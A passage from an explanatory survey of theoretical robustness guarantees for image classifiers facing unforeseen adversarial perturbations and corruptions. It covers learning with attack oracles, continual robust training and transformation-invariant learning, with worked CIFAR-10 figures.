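| ℓ2 0.5 to ℓ∞ 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2 0.5 to ℓ2 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

Ten of the twelve predictions are above 2.30, so they don't rule out a network that does worse than one that ignores the image. The other two, in the last row, are below the measured loss. A valid upper limit can't be below the measured loss, so at least one of the estimated constants must have been too small. The paper acknowledges that its bounds can be quite loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly.

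None of these targets is a common corruption, but a rough limit can be calculated for a change in contrast. If the ℓ2-trained network with the penalty were linear, its measured variation of 0.20 over a ball of diameter 1 would mean that an ℓ2 change of length L could move its logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, by at most 0.20L. Halving the contrast of the image described above is a change of length 6.9, which could move the logits by up to 1.4 and raise the cross-entropy loss by up to √2 times as much, or 2.0. Adding the network's loss of 0.85 under the training attack gives a limit of 2.8, which is again above 2.30.

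A tighter version of the theorem uses only the distance from the worst target input to the nearest source input, which lowers the limit to 2.7. For the network without the penalty, the simple calculation gives 8.3. Real networks are also not linear, and the slope measured within a radius of 0.5 is not guaranteed to hold fourteen times as far away.

This calculation uses only the length of the change, so it gives the same limit for noise, fog and lower contrast of equal length. It therefore can't reproduce the observation that the same training helps with noise but hurts with fog.

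### Learning without a description of the set

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives the learner access to an attacker instead of a description of the perturbation set. This attacker, called a perfect attack oracle, takes any classifier and any labelled input, and either returns an allowed version of the input that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

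Their simplest algorithm cycles through the training inputs, querying the oracle about each one. It updates its classifier whenever the oracle returns a mistake, and stops after a full pass without mistakes. It makes at most D updates, where D is the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner while some classifier in the class still fits every label. For n threshold rules on a line, D is about log₂ n, because each mistake can eliminate half of the remaining rules.

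To reach an adversarial risk of at most r with probability 1 − q, the algorithm needs a number of training inputs proportional to

(D + ln(1/q)) / r,

and at most D oracle calls per input. A finite D is also necessary. Thresholds at arbitrary real positions have an infinite D, so no algorithm can learn even this simple class for every hidden perturbation set. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes D finite but doesn't make the bound useful. A network with 11 million 32-bit parameters could have a D of up to about 350 million, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

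A second algorithm needs a number of training inputs that doesn't depend on D, but it can make exponentially many oracle calls. Some calls are unavoidable. With n thresholds, even a learner given the exact distribution of clean data can need on the order of log₂ n calls to identify the perturbation set.

These results assume that some classifier in the class is robust to every perturbation in the set, which is false when two types conflict strongly enough. Without that assumption, a simple algorithm guarantees a risk of at most twice the lowest achievable risk, plus a small error. This bound is uninformative on Tramèr and Boneh's distribution, where every classifier has a union risk of at least 50%, because twice that is at least 100%. An algorithm that uses more resources removes the factor of two.

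Real attacks can miss errors that a perfect oracle would find. If the learner trains with a fixed, imperfect attacker, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro can guarantee robustness only to that attacker. They also consider a deployed network that receives the correct label after each successful attack. If some classifier in the class resists everything the attacker may do, the attacker can succeed at most D times. This bound covers new types of attack, but it limits the number of failures rather than preventing the first one.

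In *Robust Online Learning*, Ashkezari (2026) lets the adversary choose the clean inputs as well as the perturbations. For a known perturbation set, he determines exactly how many mistakes the best learner must make. This number depends on which pairs of inputs can be perturbed into the same input, as in the collision arguments for two attacks. If the learner knows only that the true set is on a finite list, the bound on mistakes grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which triples when the list grows from 10 candidates to 1,000. The true set must be on the list, so a list of ℓp balls would give no guarantee for fog.

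### Adapting after a new attack appears

A defender can also wait for a new attack and then fine-tune the network on it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, formalise this with a looser limit on the loss during a grace period after each new attack and a stricter limit afterwards.

They bound the difference between one network's losses under two attacks, neither of which has to contain the other:

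difference in adversarial loss ≤ M × (A₁ + A₂) + sampling error.

Here M is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the logits, and A₁ and A₂ are the largest distances the two attacks can move the logits, each averaged over a sample of images. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of 10,000 images, the sampling error is 0.014 at 95% confidence.

After fine-tuning on a new attack, this bound limits the loss under the old one. However, calculating it requires searching for the largest logit change that the old attack can cause, and anyone who can do that can usually measure robustness to the old attack directly. For an unseen attack, one of the two distances is unknown. The bound is therefore less useful for forecasting than for designing a training penalty that keeps the logits of attacked images close to those of clean ones.

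On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning an ℓ2-robust network on local warps lowered its ℓ2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.5%. When both stages used the penalty, ℓ2 accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.2%. Then fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks lowered accuracy under local warps from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it.

Reusing old attacks during fine-tuning also helps. A network trained with both techniques had 34.9% union accuracy after four attacks in sequence. Training from scratch with max reached 37.4% but took 61 hours instead of 27.

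The penalty slightly improved accuracy under adversarially chosen snow, a weather-like attack the networks hadn't trained on. Accuracy rose from 24.6% to 28.7% after ℓ2 training and from 36.8% to 37.9% after ℓ∞ training. A penalty on logit changes under random uniform noise, which takes less compute, lowered accuracy after ℓ∞ training from 36.8% to 33.4%.

The drift formula of Wang and colleagues also gives a limit on how far fine-tuning may move the parameters. In the same notation, the average of the old and new risks doesn't rise, to a second-order approximation, if the distance moved is below

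2g cos ψ / λ.

The angle ψ must be below 90°, and calculating it requires the new attack. The condition also ensures only that average robustness does not fall, so robustness to the old attack can still fall if robustness to the new one rises by as much.

### Average accuracy under a corruption

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) studies an adversary who must choose one transformation and apply it to every input, because natural perturbations such as fog aren't chosen separately for each photograph to cause an error. If ten kinds of fog each fool a network on a different 5% of images, this adversary causes a 5% error rate, while one who chooses the fog for each image causes a 50% error rate.

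The number of training inputs needed for the weaker guarantee is proportional to

(v + ln(1/q)) / r²,

where r is now the permitted excess over the best achievable error. The quantity v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way, for the class of all classifiers applied after all the transformations. In general, v can be much larger than the VC dimension of the classifiers alone. But if the transformations are linear and the classifier's first step can be any linear map, v is no larger, because one linear map followed by another is still a linear map.

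Blurring with a fixed filter is linear, and so is scaling contrast around an image's mean brightness if no pixel value is clipped to 0 or 1. In theory, a classifier can therefore learn to handle a whole family of blurs and contrast changes without needing more images. Montasser, Shao and Abbe say this result covers convolutional networks, but a convolutional layer can't represent every linear map, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. The number of images given by the formula is also discouragingly large. For a VC dimension of ten million and r = 0.1, it is about a billion, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

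The learner also has to know the family of transformations and train on it. When nobody knows which transformations matter, Montasser, Shao and Abbe suggest choosing a broad family and looking for a classifier that does well on as many of its transformations as possible. This approach gives no guarantee for a corruption outside the family.

Testing on a modest sample of the corruption is more informative about average accuracy than any of these bounds. If someone tests a finished network on 1,000 randomly chosen foggy photographs, its accuracy on all photographs from the same source lies within 4.3 percentage points of its measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. This holds however the network was trained, but it doesn't extend to thicker fog.
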